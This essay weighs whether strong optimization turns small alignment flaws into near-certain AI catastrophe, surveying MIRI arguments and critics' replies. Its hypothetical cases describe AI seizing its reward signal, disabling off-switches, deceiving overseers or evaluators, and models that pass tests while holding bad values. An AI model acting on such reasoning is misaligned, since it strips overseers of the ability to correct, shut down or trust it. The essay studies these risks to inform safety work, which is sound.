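# Does adversarial optimization turn small alignment flaws into near-certain AI failure?

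## What the argument claims and what it needs

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line, and they cannot fully check what the training has produced. Some researchers conclude that AI far more capable than people would almost certainly cause catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. One of their arguments is that a very capable AI compares enormous numbers of possible actions and takes those that score best on its own measure. If its goals or safeguards contain even a small flaw, they argue, the AI will find and exploit it because it searches so widely. Someone with modest doubt that the designers removed every flaw would then have to consider catastrophe nearly certain, with a probability of about 95% or more.

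The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Yudkowsky took the argument's central comparison from computer security, where designers expect an intelligent enemy.

### The terms in one example

A bounty on rats illustrates most of the argument's terms. The AI Safety Book recounts that the authorities in Hanoi once paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People cut off the tails without killing the rats, and the rat population grew.

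The authorities were the overseers. In AI, the overseers are the people and institutions that train, test, deploy and correct a system. The number of tails was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the overseers wanted. The rat catchers were optimizers, because they searched for the way of earning the bounty that paid best. Optimization pressure is the intensity of such a search. A thousand catchers copying whatever pays exert far more of it than one catcher trying two methods. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target under this pressure.

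Suppose the city had also refused tails from the countryside and put guards on the roads. The guards would have been a constraint, and an unwatched road would have been a constraint flaw. The catchers wanted tails rather than a city with fewer rats, which was a goal flaw. Both are alignment flaws, which are gaps between how an optimizer behaves, or would behave, and what its overseers intend. The definition includes how an optimizer would behave because the flaw in the bounty existed before the first catcher noticed it. Exploiting a flaw means using it to get a result that the overseers did not want.

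### The security mindset and its transfer to AI

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a children's ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send to the company, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down. The security mindset is this habit of assuming that a design is flawed and asking how an intelligent opponent would break it.

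An opponent may find faults that ordinary use would never reveal. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, that is one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A computer receiving a billion random inputs a second would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the optimization, because any process that systematically selects for odd states can reach states that chance would not.

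Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *AI safety mindset*, an entry on the reference site Arbital that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2017. Computer security presumes an opponent who will look for every weakness, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than its designers puts a similar strain on a design. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands, while the designer of a secure system has to find one that survives every attack, or at least every attack the opponents can think of. Having to survive every attack makes success harder to reach and also harder to recognize, since a design that has survived a hundred attacks may still fail against the next. Yudkowsky offers this as a metaphor, and it slightly understates what a bridge must do, which is to hold in every storm of its working life, though storms don't seek out a bridge's weakest joint as an attacker would.

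A story in the same entry shows how broad "every attack" is. A builder protects a dangerous function with a random 20-character password. The computer sits in a fortress, and the builder has proved mathematically that the program answers only "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer explains how to extract the password by timing the answers. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. By repeating guesses to average out the noise, the attacker learns the first letter and moves on to the second. For a password in lower-case letters, that means testing 26 candidates at each of 20 positions, or 520, compared with about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords for blind guessing. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the program's answers and not their timing.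 The cryptographer concedes that such attacks generally fail in real life because professionals know about timing and hide it, although a more complicated version worked against web servers in 2003.

An AI project can produce an adversary without starting with one. Yudkowsky grants that an AI would not be an adversary if it were well made, but calls this a large "if". His main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which acts to maximize a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could collect more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. AIXI would then be working as defined, since it is defined only to maximize the signal. Yudkowsky's first advice is therefore to avoid building an AI that people would have to outwit.

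A commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that the comparison extends this far, and distinguishes two worries. Developers may optimize a system for some X and regret getting it, or they may optimize for X and get a system that pursues a different aim, Y. The commenter thinks it sensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but objects that Yudkowsky asserts but does not show that the second problem resembles defending against an intelligent attacker. Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y may deliberately pretend to pursue X, in which case its developers would face something like an attacker. This answers the objection for systems able and inclined to pretend, but experience with passwords cannot settle whether training produces such systems.

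### The thesis of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement from the same year, says the institute's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively.

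AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) begins the argument with training. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs look right, without knowing which internal drives produce those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Sugar carried energy, so evolution favored people who enjoyed it, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. Similarly, an AI trained to win approval may acquire a drive that coincides with approval only under training conditions. Once it has more power over its surroundings, it may satisfy that drive in ways nobody wanted. It could do this without malice, just as people who clear a forest for its land bear no ill will toward the orangutans in it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the AI would win a conflict, even if we can't predict how, just as we can be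 sure the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player without predicting its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival and that present methods are bad at instilling them, so an AI will almost certainly end up with other goals. This failure would occur before the finished AI searches for anything, so the case does not depend on a small flaw in a nearly correct AI. The *IABIED Book Review* likens their confidence to that of someone who doesn't know which lottery number will come up but is still very sure of not winning. Critics answer that training does not draw goals at random. A similar count would imply that large neural networks cannot handle new data, since most of the settings that fit the training data do badly elsewhere, but trained networks regularly handle it well. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests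 on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the book's case as open.

The book lists space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security as three fields in which engineers face comparable difficulties. One critic summarized in the review rejects such comparisons because neural networks tolerate changes well. Swapping two nearby layers of a network often does little harm, whereas swapping two parts of a rocket destroys it. This is good evidence that networks withstand accidental damage, but much weaker evidence that they withstand a search for inputs that make them fail, because the program with one bad input in 10²³⁰⁰ would also pass any test with random inputs.

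### The argument as four premises

Without its comparisons, the argument from search to catastrophe needs the following:

1. Some alignment flaw remains in the AI's goals or constraints when the AI becomes very capable.
2. The AI searches its options in a way that reaches the flaw, and exploits it.
3. The AI gets there before its overseers find the flaw and repair it.
4. The result is catastrophe, and not damage that people can repair.

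All four have to hold together, so near-certainty at the end requires near-certainty at every step.

The argument depends on the third premise more than its place in the list suggests. Engineers ordinarily find faults by letting things fail, and then fix them. MIRI's researchers doubt that this will work for superintelligence, and give two reasons in *The Problem*. First, many of the relevant problems do not naturally appear in weaker systems, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". Second, an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because changing its goal would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. The book makes a similar point about space probes, which engineers usually cannot repair after launch.

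Yudkowsky described the commercial version of the problem in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Software firms fix the bugs that crash their product in ordinary testing and then ship it. Holes that show up only under hostile optimization remain, and someone else finds them before the firm does. In the dialogue, a fictional security expert puts the odds against a company that plans to build trading drones at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might multiply its chances by five, bringing the odds to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0% chance of success. These figures apply to a company whose head sees no need to worry about fraud. The same character allows that a sounder project might start with a 15% chance of success and raise it to 30% or 80%. The extreme odds thus depend on the first premise, because they come from a judgment that this particular design will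 be full of holes.

### Three ways of reaching a flaw

Discussions of the second premise often run together three different accounts of how an AI comes to hit a flaw.

In the security account, the AI is an opponent that treats its overseers' rules as obstacles and looks for a weak point, as the cryptographer looked for the timing leak. MIRI's researchers argue that the AI needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who stands in the way or reaches for the off switch is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. The account does require that the AI pursue its goal persistently over long periods, and that the goal conflict with what the overseers want. If both conditions hold, even a very rare flaw is dangerous, because the AI is looking for it.

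Selection can also magnify errors without an opponent. Yudkowsky gives an example in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*. Someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the chooser's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by $100. None of the estimates is biased. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a chooser who takes the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because the largest overestimates occur among them. Likewise, an AI that seeks a high score on a proxy would tend to choose options whose true value the proxy overstates, even if it wasn't looking for the proxy's errors. A wider search would find smaller loopholes.

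*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) turns this into an explicit argument. It argues that some discrepancy between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable, which makes general-purpose AI a candidate for severe failure under strong optimization. This qualified claim is appropriate because, as Yudkowsky concedes in *Goodhart's Curse*, no one has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the effect. He also includes a case from Scott Garrabrant in which the effect does little harm. If the proxy and target are positively correlated and follow a joint bell-curve distribution, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best strategy and will probably yield a very high target value too.

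The third account needs only repetition, not search. Suppose that a flaw exists and that each task has one chance in 10,000 of setting it off by accident. Over 30,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because the tasks' outcomes can share a cause. If the first thousand tasks go well because the system is sound, the next thousand will go well for the same reason. Yudkowsky makes a related point about defenses in MIRI's dialogue on ordinary paranoia. He argues that hiding seven keys in different places on a computer protects it hardly better than hiding two, because an attacker who has read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

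Each account requires different evidence. When an AI games a badly written test to raise its score, that is a clear example of selection, but only weak evidence that the AI would plot against its overseers. A long run of harmless use is evidence that accidents are unlikely, but very little evidence about what a determined search would find.

### What search can change

On any of these accounts, search raises the chance of failure *given* that a flaw exists. It does not by itself raise the chance that a flaw exists. If "failure" means a failure that comes about through a flaw, then

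P(failure) = P(flaw) × P(failure | flaw) ≤ P(flaw).

Someone might think there is a 20% chance that a dangerous flaw remains. A stronger optimizer might raise P(failure | flaw) from one in a million to nearly 1, which would raise the overall chance of failure from almost nothing to almost 20%. But no optimizer can raise it past 20%. The same limit applies to repetition. At the per-task odds given earlier, 30,000 tasks give 20% × 95%, or 19%, and a billion tasks give 20%.

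Yudkowsky grants the underlying point. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue says that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter whether its enemy is cleverer than its designer, because the two are not in a direct contest.

A pessimist can reply that 20% is far too low. Every complicated system has some gap between what it does and what its makers intended, so P(flaw) starts close to 1, and a better search finds smaller gaps. This reply has force, but it depends on what counts as a flaw. If every trivial gap counts, the first premise is almost certainly true, but the other premises become harder to defend because many trivial gaps may do little harm. If a flaw must be a gap that a strong optimizer could turn into a catastrophe, the later premises become easier to defend, but the first needs its own argument, such as the claim that human-compatible goals are a tiny fraction of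 possible goals. An argument that uses the broad meaning for the first premise and the narrow one for the fourth does not justify near-certainty.

Training is also a search through possible AIs, and it can create a flaw by selecting an AI with the wrong goal. But developers run this search, and it ends before the finished AI starts comparing actions, so it is relevant to the first premise, not the second.

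The remaining questions follow roughly the order in which a failure would unfold. The first is what kind of flaw it is, because a wrong goal steers the AI's search, while a weak barrier may only lie in its path. The second is whether anything is searching for the flaw, and the most direct evidence is how current models behave on flawed tests. How much selection magnifies a small error and whether theorems on the fragility of human values yield a probability are both partly mathematical questions. Software then provides a long record of flaws that attackers did or did not exploit. The last two questions are how quickly flaws can be repaired and how much damage they do. Three incidents from 2026 make it possible to check these steps against real events before anyone tries to combine them into a single probability.

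## Is the flaw in the AI's goals or in its constraints?

The timing leak in Yudkowsky's story of the guarded password was only a constraint flaw. In Arbital's telling, the cryptographer compares the builder's fortress to a hundred-meter-high gate in the middle of a desert, which an intruder can walk around. The program had no aims of its own, and the leak would have done no harm if nobody had wanted the password. A constraint flaw matters only when someone or something has a reason to get past the constraint. A goal flaw can give an AI that reason, because its overseers' rules may keep it from getting the wrong thing it wants. Here, an AI "wants" something if its search ranks outcomes with that thing above outcomes without it.

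### Four combinations

For this comparison, an AI's goals are sound if it gains nothing by its own measure from harming or evading its overseers. Its constraints are sound if they block every harmful action it can find.

| | Constraints sound | Constraints flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals sound | The AI's own search causes no failure | The gap stays open, but the AI has no use for it; accidents and human attackers remain a danger |
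| Goals flawed | The AI looks for a way through and finds none | The AI finds the gap and exploits it |

The argument from search implies near-certain exploitation only if an AI's goals and constraints are both flawed. The chance that an AI deliberately exploits a hole in its safeguards cannot exceed the chance that its goals are flawed, no matter how many holes inspectors find.

Flawed goals behind sound constraints are a less stable combination than the table suggests. A barrier is sound only if the AI can't find a way through it, so a barrier that holds one model may fail against its successor. Yudkowsky distinguishes security that stops a little brother, security that stops a major government and security that stops a superintelligence, and considers the last unobtainable. If he is right, an AI with flawed goals will eventually exploit a weakness in any barrier, and the outcome depends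 on the goals alone.

### Never having to outwit the AI

Yudkowsky argues that a plan which relies on constraints to contain an AI has already gone wrong. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should build an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AI has an off-switch, they should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later whether to guard it. Similarly, nuclear engineers build a containment shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan on a meltdown just because they expect the shell to hold.

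The reasoning behind the rule is that everything an AI computes follows from code that people chose to run. If the AI searches for a way out of its box, its builders are running that search and relying on it to find nothing. To be confident that it will find nothing, they would have to rule out every escape route, including those no human has thought of.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* ranks three approaches to AI safety, using internet access as an example. A directed AI does good things with a connection because it aims at good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI that suddenly gets a connection does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet approved the internet as something for it to think about. Opposition means cutting the cable and shielding the hardware in case the AI wants to get out. Yudkowsky recommends relying on direction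 and limitation, and adding opposition only as a fallback.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky imagines an AI without constraints and asks whether it would cause disaster if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would, only ignorance or weakness is holding it back. He would treat that as a bug, just as NASA would not tolerate a program that blew up a rocket whenever four planets lined up, even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years. Designers applying the test would make the AI pause itself until someone had approved a new ability, rather than rely on programmers to notice sudden gains in ability and press a pause button.

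A critic in Arbital's comments finds this too ambitious for a world of many interacting AIs. The critic does not expect one AI to pull far ahead of the rest unnoticed, and thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. Yudkowsky replies that a well-designed system should detect the gap and stop. His test is a sensible standard for designers, but failing it is weak evidence that a disaster will happen. Most people who would be dangerous if they were all-powerful do little harm with the power they have.

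Pessimists and their critics agree on what to build. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), disputes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wants developers to aim for AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue despite having imperfect values. Researchers often call such an AI corrigible, though they also use the word more narrowly to mean willing to accept correction or shutdown. As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also think this is the better near-term aim, but they expect it to fail. Arbital calls putting the non-adversarial principle into practice "a major open problem". Both sides want to avoid having to outwit an AI that wants to get around its overseers, but they disagree about whether anyone can build one that doesn't want to.

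### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, shows how a goal can create a conflict without any faulty barrier. Yudkowsky (2015) likens it to the perfect rolling sphere of physics exercises, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before anything more complicated. AIXI considers every environment *e* that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(*e*)), where K(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, so simpler environments count for more. Among all possible policies *p*, which are complete rules for acting on whatever it observes, it follows the one with the highest value of

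Σ 2^(−K(*e*)) × V(*p*, *e*),

where V(*p*, *e*) is the total reward that the policy would collect on average in that environment. As observations come in, it shifts the weight toward environments that predicted them. No real computer could carry out this calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AIXI is optimal only on this weighted average, so another agent may do better in a particular environment.

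AIXI's formula doesn't include what its programmers hoped to achieve, so AIXI would seize the button they use to reward it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers building the button into the agent as a sealed box, and even making the box intelligent enough to punish tampering. An agent that understood its situation would still gain by taking over the box.

Changing the agent's goal works where these defenses fail. AIXI in effect rates a plan by how high it predicts the box's output will be, so a plan to rewire the box gets the highest rating. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead predicts a plan's outcome and uses the box as it is now to score that outcome. The unaltered box gives a low score to a future in which someone has rewired it, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. But Dewey's agent still needs a box that scores outcomes correctly. If the box scores only whether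 people get what they want, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

An agent can take over its reward without harming anyone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent may have access to a "delusion box" that feeds it false observations showing the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P, while leaving it alone is worth at most *r*P + (1 − P), so the agent will certainly prefer the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that earns 0.9 by honest work would switch at the latest when it was about 91% sure that the box existed, and it could become surer by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking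 knowledge instead of reward would not consistently make this choice.

The conflict with people comes from how far ahead the agent counts its rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent that maximizes its reward from now until the end of time. To keep a rigged reward signal running, it must prevent people from switching it off and must secure electricity and spare parts, which could mean controlling much of the economy. An agent that counted only the next hour's reward might also rig the signal, but it would gain nothing from securing electricity for the next century. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* discusses such short-sightedness as a possible remedy, along with concerns about it. Letting the agent learn what the reward stands for may not help, because it may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased people,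 and no observation can prove it wrong.

### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who notice a goal flaw may forbid the behavior it produced instead of correcting the goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the behavior tends to return in a slightly different form. In its example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine. They ban all known drugs, so it proposes to invent a new one. They ban the AI from drugging people, so it plans to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise voluntary heroin use. After they ban that too, it returns to taking out the garbage and appears safe, until it is too capable for anyone to edit and considers altering people's brains directly.

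Each ban in the story is a constraint, and the uncorrected goal gives the AI a reason to look for any gap in it. Suppose the AI scores heroin at 100, a thousand close variants at between 99 and 100, and honest helpfulness at 60. Banning heroin lowers the AI's best available score by less than one point, and the programmers would need a thousand more bans before helpfulness scored highest. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that if a behavior was bad enough to need a patch, the AI's own measure probably rated it highly. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people soon replace it with a barely legal version.

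Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the problem. The AI must be searching for whatever serves some criterion, the domain must be too complicated for people to list every near-equivalent of what they ban, and the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value there. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can check every square and confirm that none is a near-copy of the center. Chess meets the second condition but fails the third because the program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep adding patches.

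Shutdown buttons meet all three conditions. An AI whose task is to fetch coffee can't do it after someone switches it off. If its programmers reward it for having a button, it does best when nobody presses the button. If they also reward it for being switched off when people want that, it gains by changing what people want. An AI that doesn't resist being switched off may first build a second machine to fetch the coffee. The programmers could try to keep the AI from considering the button, but an accurate model of the world would include it.

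A commenter on Arbital doubts that this will matter in practice, because building an AI to maximize something, with a list of exceptions, looks so hopeless that sensible developers will try something else. Yudkowsky answers that advanced AIs will end up maximizing something over a rich set of options, even if they have the more modest designs the commenter prefers. He also agreed to state in the entry that the problem arises from such maximizing. Given that condition, the problem is a strong objection to patching a maximizer, but it doesn't show that every trained AI is a maximizer.

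### When a goal flaw leads to resistance

Some goal flaws give an AI no reason to resist its overseers. Suppose a writing assistant has a slight, mistaken preference for long sentences. If its goal covers only the page it is writing, it would gain nothing by disabling its monitor. If its goal were to have as many long sentences in the world as possible, anyone able to correct it would be an obstacle. The preference is equally mistaken in both cases, but the second goal has a much wider scope. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) draws this distinction between open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limits in time or space, and closed-ended ones such as "have fun tonight".

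The general argument for expecting resistance is called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would tend to seek both. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that a misaligned agent's best policy will "almost always" remove the risk of shutdown at some point. "Almost always" here means for most of a broad range of possible goals, and the exceptions could include a goal that developers had successfully trained to include deference. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that an agent with randomly chosen desires would only be biased toward such choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that no such bias is needed, because an early shutdown sets back any goal that the AI needs time to achieve.

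The reply is correct about the setback, but resisting also carries a risk. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the overseers will stop an AI before it finishes its task. The AI could try to disable the off-switch, with a chance *f* that the attempt backfires and ends the task. If it cares only about finishing, the attempt is worthwhile when *f* is smaller than *q*. On a ten-minute errand with a one in 1,000 chance of interruption, the attempt would have to be more than 99.9% reliable. On a century-long project with a 90% chance of interruption, even an attempt that fails 89% of the time would be worthwhile. A narrow aim therefore protects people from an AI of limited ability, but the protection shrinks as the AI becomes better at resisting. For an all-powerful AI, *f* is zero, so disabling the switch would be worthwhile even on the errand.

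This calculation changes if the AI's goals include deference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for its goal. Money would help most people get what they want, but many won't abandon their scruples for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that an AI's goals may include respect for human preferences, which can conflict with preserving itself. If the AI counts tampering as a loss *d*, measured as a fraction of what the task is worth to it, tampering is worthwhile only when *f* + *d* is less than *q*. If *d* is at least as large as *q*, tampering isn't worthwhile however capable the AI becomes.

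Carlsmith's case for instruction-following AI relies on the AI rejecting rogue actions as such. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued hard enough, would leave a world that people consider nearly worthless. But he thinks an AI with strange or inaccurate values can still be safe if it rejects rogue actions in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though specially crafted pictures can fool them. The comparison is weakest when the AI's own planning produces the equivalent of those pictures. An AI that also has some long-term aim may look for a harmful plan that it doesn't recognize as rogue, and Carlsmith concedes that his proposal doesn't remove this danger.

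Deference also has to survive when the AI builds other AIs. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky suggests aiming first for an AI that leaves its safety measures alone, because one that was enthusiastic about them might act on its own ideas of what they should do. But an AI that is indifferent to a safety measure in its own code will tend to leave that code out when it rewrites itself.

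The AI company Anthropic tries to give its Claude models both good values and a separate commitment to human oversight. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a model with bad values that accepts oversight gives people the chance to avert disaster, while one with good values that rejects oversight may avoid catastrophe, but only by luck. A model that lacks both could be catastrophic. Some people mentioned in *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion of the document, would prefer models that just follow their current instructions. They worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert oversight for the greater good.

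This worry affects the odds of failure because a second safeguard helps most when it does not fail together with the first. If training went wrong on values 10% of the time and on deference 10% of the time, independently, both would go wrong in 1% of cases. If the same weakness in training caused both failures, they would occur together in 10% of cases.

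## Is anything searching for the flaw?

An AI gets both its values and its deference from training, so it matters whether anything works against the developers during training. Moderates' main reply is that usually nothing does. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes this as the central argument of those who doubt that AI alignment needs a security mindset.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who estimated the chance of doom at about 5%, compares training with security, where a product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers study it and change their methods. Developers train models by gradient descent, which changes a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its error on the training examples. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the developers' method, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time should do as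 well the next time.

Pope does expect adversaries once a model is in use, since some users write prompts designed to make it break its rules. But it is those users who search for the flaws, and the chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward prompts that would defeat it. People have similar weak points. Torture or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid both. Pope thinks the important question is whether a system moves toward or away from situations that would break its values.

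The 99% figure is illustrative. A 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable, though it is far below 95%. The comparison also assumes that developers use whatever the method produces, but in practice they test models and keep the ones that pass. Suppose one model in 100 has bad values but knows what the testers want and always passes. If half of the good models pass, about 2% of the passing models are bad. If the test is so demanding that only one good model in 100 passes, about half of the passing models are bad. The developers' own selection causes this increase from 1%, without anyone trying to defeat the training method.

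### A neutral search can produce an opponent

In the online discussion of Pope's argument, one critic replied that AI projects aim to build intelligence, so the project itself may produce the opponent. The critic said computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the opponent thinks back. Pope answered that the mathematics of training doesn't think back. The critic agreed, but described training as a search through possible programs for one that does well on a particular error measure and set of examples. The critic added that the program it finds may well think, and may think about its overseers. Another participant observed that saying the laws of training don't think back is a separate claim from saying the minds it produces don't.

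Both sides accept that gradient descent isn't trying to trick anyone, and that a misaligned AI would be an opponent against which the security mindset is appropriate. Pope adds that an opponent who might exist later cannot interfere with research today. They disagree about how many combinations of error measure and examples would produce a misaligned AI. The critic thinks most would. Pope points to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before developers train it for particular tasks. With enough pretraining, a language model given a few ambiguous examples tends to pick up the grammatical rule instead of a superficial shortcut. This is evidence that a model can learn the intended lesson from ambiguous examples, but deference may be harder to learn than grammar.

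If a failed training run can produce a model that works against its developers, they need a very low failure rate, because they may be unable to correct the failure afterwards. Until that happens, failures come from chance, not from an opponent. A detector that misses one misaligned model in 1,000 at random may be good enough, but it could miss most of them if the models learned what it looks for.

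Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, had a similar argument with Yudkowsky years earlier. He was the commenter on Arbital who distinguished between getting the X you optimized for and getting a system that wants some Y. He accepts that the second can happen, and perhaps generally does. But he considers it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence.

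Yudkowsky's answer relies on evolution. A simple search for fitter organisms, run for long enough, produced humans, who need technical training even to understand what evolution selected them for. He also says that training a program to play Go yields something that optimizes a target related to winning, and that engineers can get the two close enough with some work. But they do this within the tight logic of a game board, and he expects the gap between the intended goal and what the system optimizes to be larger in the real world. Evolution shows that a search can produce a mind with other aims, but we can't estimate from a single case how often this happens. The Go example also slightly supports the moderates, because those programs search far better than any human player and still try to win at Go.

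Christiano also argues for dealing with obvious deal-breakers first, such as a safety method that makes an AI 100 times as expensive to run. Researchers who work on flaws that look troubling only to someone with a security mindset have less time for these problems. He would become more cautious once the field knows which methods could work at all, and he guesses that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too. This order makes sense if progress is gradual, and Christiano says he finds MIRI's expectation of a very fast takeoff implausible. If he is wrong about that, researchers may never get to the subtler flaws.

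### Pleasing a judge and caring about the work

An AI with flawed goals might still have no interest in finding the flaws. The alignment researcher Alex Turner distinguishes between an agent that tries to get the highest score from an evaluator and one that has values and acts on them. In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. The boy might come to want whatever his mother would *rate* as hard work, or he might come to want to work hard.

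At first both boys study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Suppose two hours of mathematics is worth 8 points as work and she rates it 8, while an hour of mathematics and an hour of hanging around the gym is worth 5 and she rates it 9. The first boy chooses the plan with the gym, and the second does two hours of mathematics. As the first boy gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in his mother's judgment. In Turner's deliberately absurd ending, he discovers that certain scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million. The second boy has no reason to write the scribbles, because scribbling isn't work.

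The mother's judgment has the same flaw in both versions, but only the first boy gains by looking for it. The second may still misjudge what counts as hard work, but he doesn't look for such mistakes. If he is thoughtful, he avoids anything likely to fool him, because being fooled would mean working less. Turner thinks this is how people ordinarily escape the worst effects of selection. Someone in a bad mood who is choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one, but won't go looking for the project that would confuse them most.

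An agent doesn't become a score-seeker just by judging its options. Someone who considers five outings with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is aiming at fun, not at a high estimate of fun. Being trained with scores doesn't by itself make an AI a score-seeker either, because the term refers to what the finished AI aims at. Giving a true score-seeker a simpler task doesn't help much, because an AI that wants a high rating for planting flowers has as much reason to fool its judge as one that wants a high rating for improving human welfare.

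Turner shows that having imperfect values does not by itself make an agent search for the flaws in them. This is a serious problem for the claim that an optimizer will exploit *any* flaw in its goals. But Turner assumes that developers can build an AI like the second boy, and that it will value roughly the right thing.

Critics have attacked both assumptions. Suppose developers want diamonds, but the AI learns a slightly different idea of what a diamond is and fills a warehouse with something the developers consider fake. The AI would think it had found a clever way to make diamonds and had fooled nobody, but its developers would say it had found a loophole. The conflict between them remains, and it seemed to disappear only because the story was about the AI's view of its own values.

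The other objection concerns training. To teach her son to value work, the mother has to recognize the right behavior so that she can reward it. If she keeps rewarding trips to the gym, he may come to value the gym instead. Good evaluation therefore seems necessary for both boys. The critic who raised this allowed that an 80% solution could be enough to instill good values, while a score-seeker's judge might need to be more than 99% reliable. The defender of Turner's view agreed that the better design wasn't obvious, but thought instilling values was more promising on balance.

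Carlsmith makes a related distinction for the instruction-following AI he hopes developers will build. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith compares ruling out dishonest actions to recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which seems to require a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. An AI might learn "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. That need not make the AI dangerous, since two honest people with slightly different ideas of honesty also nearly always agree.

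But the nearest unblocked strategy problem can also arise within a single AI. If an AI's owner tells it to make as much money as possible within the law, any profitable crime that its idea of "lawful" fails to rule out is an attractive plan. Carlsmith doesn't think an absolute prohibition would solve this, because an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with the tiniest risk of saying something false. He would give the rule a large but finite weight, so a big enough gain could still outweigh it.

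### Which boy do current systems resemble?

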